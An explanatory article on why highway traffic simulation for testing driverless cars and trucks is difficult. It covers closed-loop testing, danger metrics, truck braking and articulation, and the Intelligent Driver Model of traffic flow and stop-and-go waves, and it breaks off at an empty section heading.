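# Highway traffic simulation for autonomous-vehicle safety testing, and why it can be harder than urban simulation

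## What does a traffic simulator do in a safety test?

A traffic simulator is a program that calculates how vehicles move along a road and respond to one another. Developers of driverless cars and trucks use simulators to test their driving software because the events that matter most for safety are too rare and too dangerous to wait for in real traffic. *Towards Interactive Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Liu, Zhao and Sun, 2024) cites an estimate that a developer would have to drive billions of kilometres to validate an automated vehicle on the road. In a simulator, a developer can repeat one difficult merge thousands of times, changing a speed or a gap each time.

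The vehicle under test is the automated vehicle whose safety the simulation measures. Every other vehicle in the scene is a background vehicle. A highway is any road with separated directions of travel, ramps and no level crossings, including freeways, motorways and expressways.

### Traffic and images

Driving software often has one part that turns camera images and lidar data (distances measured by laser) into a list of nearby objects, and another that plans a path among them. A simulator can therefore supply artificial sensor data to the first part, or supply the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles directly to the second.

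*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system in which one component renders camera and lidar data from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a recorded drive, and a separate component moves the cars, pedestrians and riders. The rendering introduces errors. One driving system's object detector scored 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on rendered ones, and 0.242 on rendered ones with the viewpoint three metres to the side of the recorded route. A tester who sees a crash in such a system has to ask whether the driving software or the rendered image was at fault. The argument about highways concerns how road users move, which can be studied without images.

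### One run, from first scene to score

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this simpler kind, without images. It begins with a map and a short stretch of recorded traffic. The simulator stores each vehicle's position, heading, speed, length and width. The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses a path, uses the map and the vehicles' recent histories to propose where to go next. A controller converts the proposal into motion. At the same step, a traffic model calculates where the background vehicles go, and all the new positions and speeds become the input to the next step.

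The simulator takes ten steps per second, so the eight-second runs in which Peng and colleagues compared traffic models had 80 steps each. Their system ranks the background vehicles by closeness to the vehicle under test, relative speed and difference in heading, and lets only the highest-ranked ones respond. The rest repeat their recorded movements, which saves computation and keeps the traffic as a whole close to the recording.

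At the end, the simulator computes a score from several components, including collisions, comfort and progress along the route. Progress has to count because a vehicle that stopped in its lane might otherwise earn a good safety score. The score for a scene drops to zero if the vehicle has a severe collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or makes very little progress. Peng and colleagues also report the share of scenes with a score above zero and the share in which every core component exceeds 0.5. The second figure reveals planners that make up for weak safety with excellent comfort.

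### Open loop and closed loop

That run is an example of closed-loop simulation, in which the actions of the vehicle under test change what it meets next. In an open-loop test, the software receives a recorded situation and proposes a path, which the tester compares with the path the human driver took. The next recorded situation follows regardless of what the software proposed.

Suppose the software steers 20 centimetres too far to the left every second. An open-loop test puts the vehicle back in the middle of its lane after each second, so each error stays at 20 centimetres. In a closed-loop test the errors add up, and after five seconds the vehicle is a metre off centre.

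An open-loop test also hides some choices that a driver has to make. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of real and synthetic highway work-zone scenes, includes a closed-loop comparison of two planners. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02, but the runs showed a trade-off between progress along the route and safety. Open-loop replay cannot show this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the vehicle gets. The comparison could only use the synthetic scenes because the real ones are logged sensor data without a simulator.

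In a closed-loop simulation, other drivers may still not respond to the vehicle under test. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the vehicle under test drives freely and receives fresh simulated observations, but every other vehicle keeps to its recorded path. If the vehicle under test brakes, its view of the road changes, but the car behind continues at its recorded speed. Reactive traffic, in which background vehicles respond to the vehicle under test and to one another, needs a source of behaviour beyond the recorded paths.

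### Where background vehicles get their behaviour

Simulators draw on four sources, often in combination.

In log replay, background vehicles repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the vehicle under test does. Real drivers made those movements, but they were responding to other vehicles, not the one under test.

Hand-written rules calculate each vehicle's motion from a formula, most often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets acceleration from the vehicle's speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead, and how fast that gap is closing. These vehicles react to other traffic, but Liu and colleagues argue that they tend to drive too cautiously to produce the high-risk situations a test needs.

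Imitation learning trains a driving model to reproduce recorded behaviour. The model can drive much like a human, but small errors may accumulate over a run until it is in situations unlike any in its training data.

Self-play trains a driving model in traffic made up of copies of itself. The model learns only from reward, so the method doesn't need recordings of human drivers, but it also doesn't guarantee that the vehicles will drive as people do.

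Some researchers still test with log replay even when reactive traffic is available. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (March 2026) uses reactive traffic for training but log replay for the final test. Its reason is that a score from reactive traffic mixes the errors of the driving software with those of the traffic model. Replay is also the same every time, so two planners face identical conditions. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their background vehicles follow the recorded path and speed until something blocks the way, and then the IDM controls the braking.

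### Measuring danger and measuring likeness

Testers need to measure both how close a situation came to a crash and how far simulated traffic strays from a recording.

The vehicle under test is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A truck travelling at 25 metres per second completes a cut-in (a lane change into the gap directly ahead), leaving 30 metres between its rear bumper and the front of the vehicle under test. In the recording, both vehicles hold their speeds for the moment. A simulated copy of the truck starts from the same spot but travels at 26 metres per second, so it moves one metre further ahead of the real truck each second, reaching a five-metre lead after five seconds.

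| Measure | Definition | Value in this scene |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Gap divided by the follower's speed | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.0 s |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Gap divided by the closing speed | 30 ÷ (30 − 25) = 6.0 s |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it | The truck's rear leaves a patch at 0 s and the follower arrives at 1.0 s, so 1.0 s |
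| Average displacement error (ADE) | Average distance between the simulated path and the recorded one | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3 m |
| Final displacement error (FDE) | Distance between the two paths at the end | 5 m |

The two purposes are connected. Replacing the real truck with the simulated one lowers the closing speed from 5 to 4 metres per second and raises the TTC from 6.0 to 7.5 seconds. A 4% error in the truck's speed therefore produces a 25% error in TTC, a measure of danger. ADE and FDE alone do not reveal this, because they measure how far the truck strayed, not whether that made the scene safer or more dangerous.

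Each danger measure also misses some dangers. TTC is calculated as if both vehicles will keep moving as they are, so it is infinite whenever the gap is not closing. A car five metres behind a truck, with both travelling at 30 metres per second, has an infinite TTC, but its time headway is less than 0.2 seconds, too short for its driver to react if the truck braked. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reports that regulators in several countries use time headway in their recommendations and as a threshold for fines.

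PET is calculated from what happened, not from a forecast. In the example it equals the time headway, because one vehicle follows the other in the same lane at a steady speed. It is more informative where paths cross. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* is a program that searches the output of traffic simulators for near misses. According to its 2008 manual, it reports both measures for every conflict it finds, and a PET of zero means a collision. The program can sort conflicts by the angle between the vehicles into rear-end (below 30 degrees), lane-change (30 to 85 degrees) and crossing (above 85 degrees). Crossing conflicts are largely absent on a road without junctions.

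TTC works somewhat better on highways than at junctions. Westhofen and colleagues judge it a good indicator when one vehicle follows another, which is what vehicles on a highway do most of the time. At a junction it often fails because a simple projection of two crossing vehicles seldom puts both at the same point at the same instant, so the formula returns infinity even when the scene may be quite dangerous. TTC also becomes less sensitive on highways when vehicles are doing more than following one another. Westhofen and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

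### The claim about highways

In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) argue that highways are a distinct problem because highway traffic covers a broader range of speeds than city traffic, varies more in density and in how drivers interact, and includes greater physical differences between vehicles. Most of them work at PlusAI, which develops software for driverless trucks. Their simulator, PHASE, uses self-play, and its model has to handle speeds from a standstill to 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and both passenger cars and articulated trucks.

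Qiu and colleagues conclude from this that a highway simulator must cover many speeds and manoeuvres, produce rare dangerous situations on demand, and make vehicles react credibly to one another. These requirements are reasonable, but a city simulator could need much the same things. Their comparison with cities also rests on argument, not experiments, since they tested their model only on highways. They acknowledge that city driving has its own difficulties in negotiation between drivers and in the layout of intersections.

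The opposite view, that highways are easier than cities, is older and probably more common. On a highway, a vehicle mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance. Lee (2025) points out in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* that a vehicle there is unlikely to meet pedestrians, cyclists or complicated four-way intersections, and that many self-driving projects began on freeways for this reason. The journalist Andrew J. Hawkins, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), likewise says the industry assumed for years that freeways would be easy and dense cities would be the real challenge.

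Both positions can be right, because people who call highways hard or easy are often answering different questions.

How hard highways are to drive depends on how often the driving software has to make a difficult decision and how much time it has to make it. For ordinary driving, the older intuition that highways are easier holds up well. Lee notes that by 2013 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had software that could navigate freeways with an employee supervising.

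Whether highways are harder to simulate depends on how hard the background vehicles are to model. Keeping a safe distance in dense traffic takes no great skill, but a simulator must accurately reproduce how dozens of other drivers adjust to one another. A lane closure, by contrast, may badly confuse an automated vehicle even though the surrounding traffic is simple to model. The construction-zone incidents behind Waymo's nationwide pause in freeway rides, which Sataua (2026) reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, are therefore weak evidence either way about how hard highways are to simulate.

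A short highway trial is weak evidence of safety, because software that makes one fatal error in every ten million kilometres will almost certainly complete ten thousand kilometres without one. According to Lee, a freeway system that works under human supervision is fairly easy to build, but one that works without it is very difficult. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving without a human backup "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). A developer can add simulated kilometres to the evidence, but they are only useful if the simulated drivers behave realistically in the rare situations that lead to crashes.

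## Why do high speeds and heavy trucks make the simulation harder?

A car in city traffic might travel at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and a car on a highway at 30 (108 km/h). Tripling the speed makes some simulation errors three times as large and some effects nine times as large, but some problems get no worse. Heavy trucks add a separate difficulty because they brake, accelerate and turn differently from cars.

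### What grows with speed

Errors in following distance mostly do not get worse at higher speeds, when measured as a share of the gap. A driver who keeps a time headway of 1.5 seconds leaves a gap of 15 metres at a city speed of 10 metres per second and 45 metres at a highway speed of 30. If the simulated car drives 4% too fast for five seconds, it closes up by 2 metres in the city and 6 metres on the highway, which is 13% of the gap in both cases. In general, a proportional speed error p lasting t seconds uses up a share p × t ÷ h of the gap, where h is the time headway, so the share does not depend on the car's speed.

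An error of fixed size does less harm on a highway. Driving 1 metre per second too fast for five seconds uses up a third of the city gap but only a ninth of the highway gap. Displacement error is measured in metres, however, so a highway simulator would look three times as far from reality as a city simulator with the same proportional speed error.

A vehicle's stopping distance is its speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time, plus v² ÷ 2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. The table assumes a dry, level road, a one-second reaction time, and steady deceleration of 7 metres per second squared for a car and 4.7 for a loaded truck. The truck's figure follows from a 2009 rule by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* requires most new tractors (the front units of articulated trucks) to stop from 60 mph (97 km/h) within 250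 feet (76 metres) when fully loaded.

| Vehicle and speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 10 m/s | 10 m | 7 m | 17 m |
| Car, 30 m/s | 30 m | 64 m | 94 m |
| Loaded truck, 25 m/s | 25 m | 66 m | 91 m |
| Loaded truck, 30 m/s | 30 m | 96 m | 126 m |

Tripling the car's speed triples its reaction distance but multiplies its braking distance by nine.

The gap a vehicle needs depends on how well the vehicle ahead can brake. When a car brakes hard, a following car with equally good brakes needs only enough gap to cover its reaction time, which is a headway of one second at any speed. A truck following a car needs more because the car can stop in a shorter distance. On the table's assumptions, the truck needs 13.5 metres at 10 metres per second, a headway of 1.35 seconds, and 61 metres at 30 metres per second, just over two seconds. A model that gives every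 driver the same fixed headway may therefore be adequate for cars but wrong for trucks.

Lanes also don't get wider as traffic speeds up, so a small error in heading takes a vehicle out of its lane sooner. A vehicle that points 1° away from its lane's direction for one second drifts 0.17 metres sideways at 10 metres per second and 0.52 metres at 30. Waymo's *In the cab with the Waymo Driver* (2020), a post about the company's driverless trucks, says a truck has about eight inches (20 cm) to spare on either side. At 30 metres per second, a 1° error uses that up in 0.4 seconds.

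### Time steps

At the common rate of ten steps per second, a vehicle moves 1 metre per step in the city and 3 metres on the highway. The longer jump is harmless in itself when one vehicle follows another, because a driver who responds one step late loses a tenth of a second of headway at either speed.

The distance a vehicle jumps in each simulation step matters more when a fast vehicle approaches something stationary, such as the back of a queue. The simulator may not register a crash until the two vehicles overlap by up to 3 metres, which makes the recorded time and place of contact less precise. City simulators have a similar problem with oncoming traffic, where two cars each travelling at 14 metres per second close 2.8 metres per step. Highways avoid this case by separating the directions of travel.

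The recordings developers use to build traffic models have time steps too. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) describes NGSIM, a widely used set of US vehicle recordings, as sampled every 0.1 seconds. For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed 110,000 vehicles on German highways from a drone at 25 images per second, so a car at 30 metres per second moves 1.2 metres between images.

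### How much road a scene needs

In ten seconds, a car covers about 100 metres at city speed and 300 at highway speed. A ten-second scene needs more road than the car covers, because the vehicle under test must still have traffic ahead of it when the scene ends, and faster vehicles must have room to approach from behind.

A test truck travelling at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres in a ten-second scene and needs perhaps 200 metres of visible road ahead when the scene ends. A car travelling at 40 metres per second that draws level with the truck at the end has to start 150 metres behind it, so the scene needs 600 metres of road in total. A ten-second city scene needs 200 metres if the vehicle under test travels at 10 metres per second, the faster car travels at 15, and 50 metres of road are visible ahead at the end.

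The longer highway scene holds only slightly more vehicles per lane than the city scene. With two-second headways and five-metre cars, each car takes up 65 metres of lane at highway speed and 25 metres at city speed, so there are about nine cars per lane in the highway scene and eight in the city scene. The limiting factor is the length of road recorded. Krajewski and colleagues filmed stretches of about 420 metres, and the median vehicle stayed in view for only 13.6 seconds, so a ten-second scene leaves little footage of that vehicle before or after it.

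Simulated roads are often short. Qiu and colleagues trained their model on maps of about 500 metres each. One solution is to build a long road and move a window along it with the vehicle under test. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses a 3,000-metre highway and a 400-metre window. If the truck is in the middle of the window, that leaves 200 metres in each direction.

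### How far away other vehicles matter

The driving software must detect other vehicles at least as far ahead as its vehicle's stopping distance. *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* (Palladin, Brucker and colleagues, 2025) puts the necessary range at 250 metres or more for speeds above 100 km/h, compared with the 50 to 100 metres usual in city driving.

*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fully loaded truck travelling at 120 km/h takes more than 150 to 200 metres to stop, so a sensor range of 80 metres, which gives only 2.4 seconds of warning, is too short. This estimate is consistent with US braking rules. With a one-second reaction time, a truck that only just meets the 2009 limit would stop from 120 km/h in about 150 metres, and one that only just met the previous limit of 355 feet (108 metres) would need about 200. Both groups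 include staff of Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, so they have an interest in the problem, but the stopping distances can be calculated without relying on their work.

Seeing that far takes a lot of computation for software that divides the road into a grid of cells, because five times the range in every direction means 25 times as many cells of the same size. Ghilotti and colleagues trained existing object detectors on their own highway recordings and then tested them. One that used only cameras scored 35.5% for objects within 50 metres and 0.3% for objects 150 to 250 metres away. The score for one that combined cameras with lidar fell from 32.3% to 22.7% between the same ranges.

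A simulator that doesn't generate images can give the planner the exact position and speed of a stopped car 250 metres ahead, even though the real vehicle might not detect that car until much later. Unless the tester limits the detection range or adds realistic detection errors, the vehicle under test will look safer than it is. This shortcut exaggerates safety less in a city, where most of the vehicles that matter are close enough for the sensors to detect well, unless something blocks the view.

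### How hard vehicles hit

A late reaction has much worse results at high speed. Suppose the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle 1.5 seconds away at the current speed. With the reaction time and brakes from the table, a car starting at 10 metres per second hits the stationary vehicle at 5.5 metres per second, while one starting at 30 hits it at 26, with 23 times as much energy.

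Mass matters as well as speed. If a 40-tonne truck runs into a two-tonne car with a speed difference of 10 metres per second and the two lock together, the car's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the truck's by 0.5. In the same collision between two cars of equal mass, each car's speed would change by 5 metres per second. NHTSA reports that 4,995 people died in US crashes involving large trucks in 2006, and that 75% of them were in another vehicle.

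Large trucks need careful modeling because of the harm their crashes do to other people, not because they are in fatal crashes unusually often for the distance they drive. *Safety Implications of Truck Regulations* (Srivastava, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 figures in which large trucks were 9% of the vehicles in fatal US crashes and drove 10% of the miles.

A count of collisions does not show how severe they were, so a tester also needs the speed, mass and direction of each vehicle just before contact. Many traffic simulators do not calculate what happens after contact. Qiu and colleagues' simulator, for example, penalises the vehicle at fault but does not calculate the physics of the impact, so it cannot show whether a truck would push a car into the next lane.

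### How an articulated truck turns

Traffic simulators usually move a car with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel in the middle of its axle and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. The vehicle moves in the direction it points, and its heading changes at a rate of (v ÷ L) × tan δ, where v is the speed, L is the distance between the axles and δ is the steering angle.

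Even in this simple model, steering is much more sensitive at high speed. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, a steering angle of 1° at 10 metres per second turns the car by 3.6° per second and produces a sideways acceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, the same angle turns it by 10.7° per second and produces 5.6 metres per second squared, so its heading changes by more than 1° in a single 0.1-second step. A simulator that limits vehicles to a short list of steering commands therefore needs those commands to be more closely spaced at highway speed.

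An articulated truck has a joint, so it needs one more quantity: the hitch angle φ between the direction of the tractor and that of the trailer. Qiu and colleagues calculate it by adding an equation to the bicycle model:

change in φ per second = r − (v ÷ l) × sin φ

Here r is how fast the tractor is turning and l is the length of the trailer. The angle opens as the tractor turns (the first term) and closes as the tractor pulls the trailer straight (the second term). The equation assumes that the hitch is directly above the tractor's rear axle. *Neural Distance-Guided Path Integral Control for Tractor-Trailer Navigation* (2026), which deals with farm vehicles, gives a fuller version that allows for a hitch behind the axle.

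On a steady curve the two terms cancel, and the trailer's axle follows a tighter path than the tractor's rear axle, which is called off-tracking. If the trailer's axle is 12 metres behind the hitch, it runs 6 metres inside the tractor's path on a street corner with a 15-metre radius, 1.5 metres inside on a ramp with a 50-metre radius, and only 12 centimetres inside on a highway curve with a 600-metre radius. Ordinary off-tracking is mostly a problem on city streets and tight ramps.

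On the main highway, the joint between tractor and trailer matters most during lane changes and sudden swerves. The trailer has to travel roughly its own length to follow the tractor's turn, so at 25 metres per second it lags by about half a second. *An Iterative Algorithm to Symbolically Derive Generalized n-Trailer Vehicle Kinematics* (Singh, Jayakumar and Rizzoni, 2025) describes two more serious effects. In rearward amplification, the trailer swings faster than the tractor, and in jackknifing, the truck folds at the hitch.

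Singh and colleagues compared a simple model of this kind with a detailed one that included tyre forces, suspension and friction at the hitch. The simple model predicted the turning motion well when the tyres slipped little, and poorly when they slipped a lot. The researchers recommend it for planning a path but not for controlling stability. It is therefore least accurate during hard braking and emergency swerves, which are among the situations a safety test most needs to simulate accurately. In those situations, a tester could use the simple model for the surrounding traffic and a detailed one for the truck under test.

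### How trucks brake and accelerate

NHTSA's tests show that there is no single correct figure for truck braking. Its engineers fitted different brakes to the same two-axle tractor and measured the average stopping distance from 60 mph with a full load:

| Brakes | Stopping distance | Average deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Drum brakes with new replacement parts | 332 ft (101 m) | 3.6 m/s² |
| Drum brakes as delivered | 241 ft (73 m) | 4.9 m/s² |
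| Disc brakes in front, drum brakes behind | 223 ft (68 m) | 5.3 m/s² |
| Disc brakes on both axles | 200 ft (61 m) | 5.9 m/s² |

The worst result came from new parts of the same type as the originals, because the replacement linings gripped less. At 30 metres per second, a truck with the worst brakes would need about 50 metres more to stop than one with the best.

NHTSA's test isolates the tractor's brakes by attaching a trailer with no working brakes, so a complete truck in good condition may stop sooner. Trucks in service may also do worse. A manufacturers' association told NHTSA that 45% of trucks in crashes where braking was the main way to avoid the collision had brakes that violated the rules. A simulator should therefore draw each truck's braking ability from a range. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*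 gives its truck a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, close to the best result in NHTSA's test.

That simulation also limits the truck's acceleration to 0.1 metres per second squared, so the truck needs 50 seconds and more than a kilometre of road to speed up from 20 to 25 metres per second. A car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds and 56 metres. A truck that has to slow down for another driver therefore takes a long time to regain its speed, and the traffic behind it has to slow down or change lanes.

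### Speed differences between cars and trucks

In Krajewski and colleagues' German recordings, average speeds cluster around 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars. At those speeds, a car 100 metres behind a truck catches up in nine seconds. Trucks made up 23% of the vehicles, compared with 3% in the highway part of NGSIM. Because much of the traffic recorded in NGSIM was dense, no vehicle in it averaged more than 75 km/h, even though the speed limit was 105 km/h. A model trained only on NGSIM will therefore have few examples of fast cars sharing the road with slow trucks.

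The contrast is probably smaller in the United States. *Expanding on Methodologies for Analyzing Truck Speeds* (2024), a Purdue University study, analysed more than 240,000 speed readings from trucks in 16 states and found median speeds from 60 mph (97 km/h) in Oregon to 69 mph (111 km/h) in Wyoming. The study did not measure cars, but it shows that speed limits are a poor guide to how fast trucks drive. Trucks drove only about 2 mph slower in Arkansas than in neighbouring Oklahoma, although the truck limit was 5 mph lower, and a similar difference in limits between Indiana and Kentucky had no statistically significant effect.

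Srivastava and colleagues name speed differences and lane changes as two critical factors in crashes on US freight routes. People disagree about whether to limit truck speeds. An association of independent truck drivers argues that speed limiters cause more conflicts with cars, while a 2012 study for the US Department of Transportation found that the benefits of slower trucks far outweighed this risk. A simulator could help settle the question only if its cars and trucks travel at different speeds.

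Small speed differences also make simulation harder, because they make overtaking slow. A 16-metre truck travelling 1 metre per second faster than another of the same length takes 92 seconds to move from 30 metres behind it to 30 metres ahead. At 21 metres per second, the overtaking truck covers almost two kilometres in that time. A ten-second scene can show only a small part of the manoeuvre, and cars may queue behind the truck throughout.

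### What a model with one vehicle type misses

Much of this difficulty disappears if every simulated vehicle has the speed, brakes and length of a car. Fewer drivers have a reason to overtake, no vehicle needs a longer gap because its brakes are weaker than those of the vehicle ahead, and no trailer is still crossing the lane line after its tractor has changed lanes. Qiu and colleagues give their driving policy each vehicle's type and dimensions as inputs, so it can drive a truck differently from a car.

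Drivers may also behave differently around trucks. *Using Drift Diffusion Model to Analyze Cars' Lane Change Decisions* (2025) sorted recordings of cars behind heavy vehicles into two groups. Drivers in the first group tended to stay close behind with a gap that kept changing, while those in the second followed at a steadier distance. The first group may have been looking for a chance to pass, although this is a guess from their movements. A model in which no car gets stuck behind a slower truck would not produce this behavior.

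The effect of trucks on the drivers behind them is easy to exaggerate. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator experiment, the fitted model gave a median time gap of 1.73 seconds behind trucks and 1.58 seconds behind cars. When people were following closely, the gaps were nearly the same, at 1.61 and 1.57 seconds. But they followed trucks closely less often, spending 39% of their time behind trucks at gaps below three seconds, compared with 56% behind cars. Adding the type of vehicle ahead to the car-following formula barely improved its predictions. The physical differences between cars and trucks therefore seem a better reason to model them separately than differences in how people follow them.

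### Is highway traffic too smooth to be difficult?

Highway vehicles move smoothly, which makes them easier to predict over a second or two. At 30 metres per second, a driver who keeps sideways acceleration below 3 metres per second squared cannot take a curve tighter than 300 metres in radius. At 10 metres per second, the limit is 33 metres, which is tight enough for some turns into a side street. Predicting that a highway vehicle will stay in its lane and hold its speed is therefore usually accurate.

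Predicting that vehicles will stay in their lanes is less reliable for a whole scene than for a single vehicle. Krajewski and colleagues counted 0.10 lane changes per vehicle over their 420 metres of road. If 25 vehicles pass through and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of changing lanes, there is a 93% chance that at least one will. Each change can make other drivers brake or move over. Ghilotti and colleagues classify 36.5% of their truck recordings as lane changes or overtaking and another 5.4% as close cut-ins, though a research collection may well contain a higher share of these than ordinary driving does.

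Smooth highway traffic can also make a poor traffic model look good. A model that kept every vehicle in its lane would be right for roughly nine in ten vehicles in the German recordings, but it would never produce a cut-in.

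## Why must one simulator handle both open road and traffic jams?

A stretch of highway that carries fast, widely spaced traffic at 6:30 in the morning can be at a crawl by 7:00. A simulator that reproduces only the open road or only the jam leaves out conditions the vehicle under test will meet, including the change between them, when fast cars reach the back of a slow queue.

### Flow, density and speed

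Traffic engineers describe a lane by its flow (vehicles passing a point per hour), its density (vehicles per kilometre of lane at one moment) and the average speed. The three are linked:

flow = density × speed

Drivers leave more space at higher speeds, so a lane can hold many cars only if they drive slowly. As density rises from zero, flow rises to a peak and then falls back to zero in a standing jam.

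The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) publishes figures from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard US reference on how much traffic a road can carry. TxDOT's *3.2.8 Validation* gives a capacity of 2,400 cars per hour per lane where free-flowing traffic travels at 70 mph (113 km/h), and 2,250 where it travels at 55 mph (89 km/h). TxDOT's *9.3.4.2 Freeways* sorts lanes into six grades by how many cars they hold per mile. Lanes with up to 11 cars per mile get the best grade, and lanes with more than 45 get the worst, which means traffic has broken down.

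| State of the lane | Density | Speed | Flow | Road per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 6.8 cars/km | 113 km/h | 770 cars/h | 146 m |
| Capacity | 28 cars/km | 86 km/h | 2,400 cars/h | 36 m |
| Standing jam | 140 cars/km | 0 | 0 | 7 m |

The jam density comes from *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, the paper by Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing that sets out the IDM. Its simulated cars are five metres long and stand two metres apart. Density changes by a factor of 20 between the first row and the last.

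A lane also carries less traffic once a queue has formed. Treiber and colleagues put this capacity drop at around 20%, while lecture notes from Mustansiriyah University (2020) give an average of about 7%. Suppose 2,300 cars per hour arrive in a lane that can carry 2,400. They flow freely until a clumsy merge or a hard stop starts a queue. With a 7% drop, about 2,230 cars per hour leave the queue, so it grows by about 70 cars an hour. With a 20% drop, 1,920 leave and it grows by 380. Either way, the lane stays congested until demand falls below the rate at which cars leave the queue. The same amount of traffic can therefore flow freely or jam, so a simulator has to reproduce the events that turn free flow into a jam.

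### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM covers both states with one formula for a driver's acceleration:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T + (v × Δv) ÷ (2 × √(a × b))

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| v | The driver's speed | varies |
| v₀ | The speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) |
| s | The gap to the vehicle ahead, bumper to bumper | varies |
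| s* | The gap the driver wants at this moment | from the second line |
| Δv | The closing speed: the driver's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead | varies |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable deceleration | 1.67 m/s² |
| T | The time headway the driver wants | 1.6 s |
| s₀ | The gap the driver leaves when standing still | 2 m |
| δ | How late the driver eases off when nearing v₀ | 4 |

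The typical values come from Treiber and colleagues. Inside the square brackets, the 1 stands for full acceleration. The next term reduces acceleration as the driver nears the desired speed, and the last term reduces it as the gap shrinks towards the desired gap.

Suppose a driver on an open road is travelling at 25 metres per second, 150 metres behind a car at the same speed. The desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.6 = 42 metres, so the acceleration is 0.73 × [1 − 0.316 − 0.078] = 0.44 metres per second squared. The driver speeds up gently, and the approach to the desired speed (0.316) limits the acceleration more than the car ahead does (0.078).

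In congestion, a driver might be travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 7. The desired gap is 2 + 16 + 13.6 = 31.6 metres, where the 13.6 metres come from the closing speed. The acceleration is 0.73 × [1 − 0.008 − 2.49] = −1.1 metres per second squared. If both cars were travelling at 10 metres per second, the desired gap would be 18 metres and the driver would accelerate slightly.

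The formula makes drivers brake harder than necessary in an emergency. A driver at 30 metres per second who is 300 metres from a stationary car must decelerate steadily at 1.5 metres per second squared to stop in time, and the IDM produces 1.4 at first. At 150 metres the driver needs 3, and the IDM produces 6.5. Treiber and colleagues credit this overreaction with making the model free of collisions. The overreaction is also one reason IDM traffic is too cautious for some safety tests.

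Setting the acceleration and the closing speed to zero gives the gap that drivers settle into at each speed. The gap is 85 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and 10 metres at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). If cars are five metres long, both gaps give a flow of about 1,200 cars per hour. A simulator may therefore match a roadside count of cars but produce a traffic jam where the real traffic was moving freely, or the reverse.

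### How a touch of the brakes becomes a wave

Suppose a car slows from 10 to 8 metres per second. With the typical values, the driver behind wants a gap of 18 metres at the old speed and 14.8 metres at the new one. If that driver continues at 10 metres per second for two seconds before matching the new speed, the gap shrinks by 4 metres to 14, which is 0.8 metres too short. The driver then has to drop below 8 metres per second for a while to restore the gap, so the next driver faces a larger slowdown than the original one. With a delay of one second, the gap would shrink only to 16 metres, and no driver would need to slow below 8 metres per second.

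With the same parameter values, the IDM formula damps disturbances on the open road and amplifies them in dense traffic. IDM drivers have no built-in reaction delay, but they change speed gradually, which has a similar effect. For small changes of speed, the growth can be calculated exactly from the formula. In a line of cars travelling at 10 metres per second, a slight ripple in which speed rises and falls every 45 seconds grows by about 3% from each car to the next, so it doubles every 23 cars and is 19 times as large after 100. At 30 metres per second, in free flow, the same ripple shrinks by about 40% per car and is practically gone after ten.

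Treiber and colleagues found a range of densities, between open road and traffic jam, in which small disturbances die out but large ones grow. Traffic on a simulated highway at such a density can flow smoothly for an hour and then jam after one bad lane change.

A ripple that grows far enough brings cars to a halt and becomes a stop-and-go wave. Cars leave at the front of the wave and join at the back, so the wave moves backwards through the traffic. Each standing car takes up 7 metres, and each driver pulls away about 1.6 seconds after the driver ahead, so the front moves back at 7 ÷ 1.6 = 4.4 metres per second (16 km/h). Treiber and colleagues report about 15 km/h both in their simulations and on real highways.

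Stop-and-go waves can form without a bottleneck. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) recounts a Japanese experiment in which they appeared among 22 vehicles driving around a single-lane ring. On real highways, a bottleneck is usually involved. Treiber and colleagues examined more than 100 breakdowns on German and Dutch highways and found a fixed cause, such as a ramp, a hill, a closed lane or an accident, in all but four. A simulator that leaves out ramps and gradients will therefore produce too few jams or put them in the wrong places.

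### Driving style changes with density

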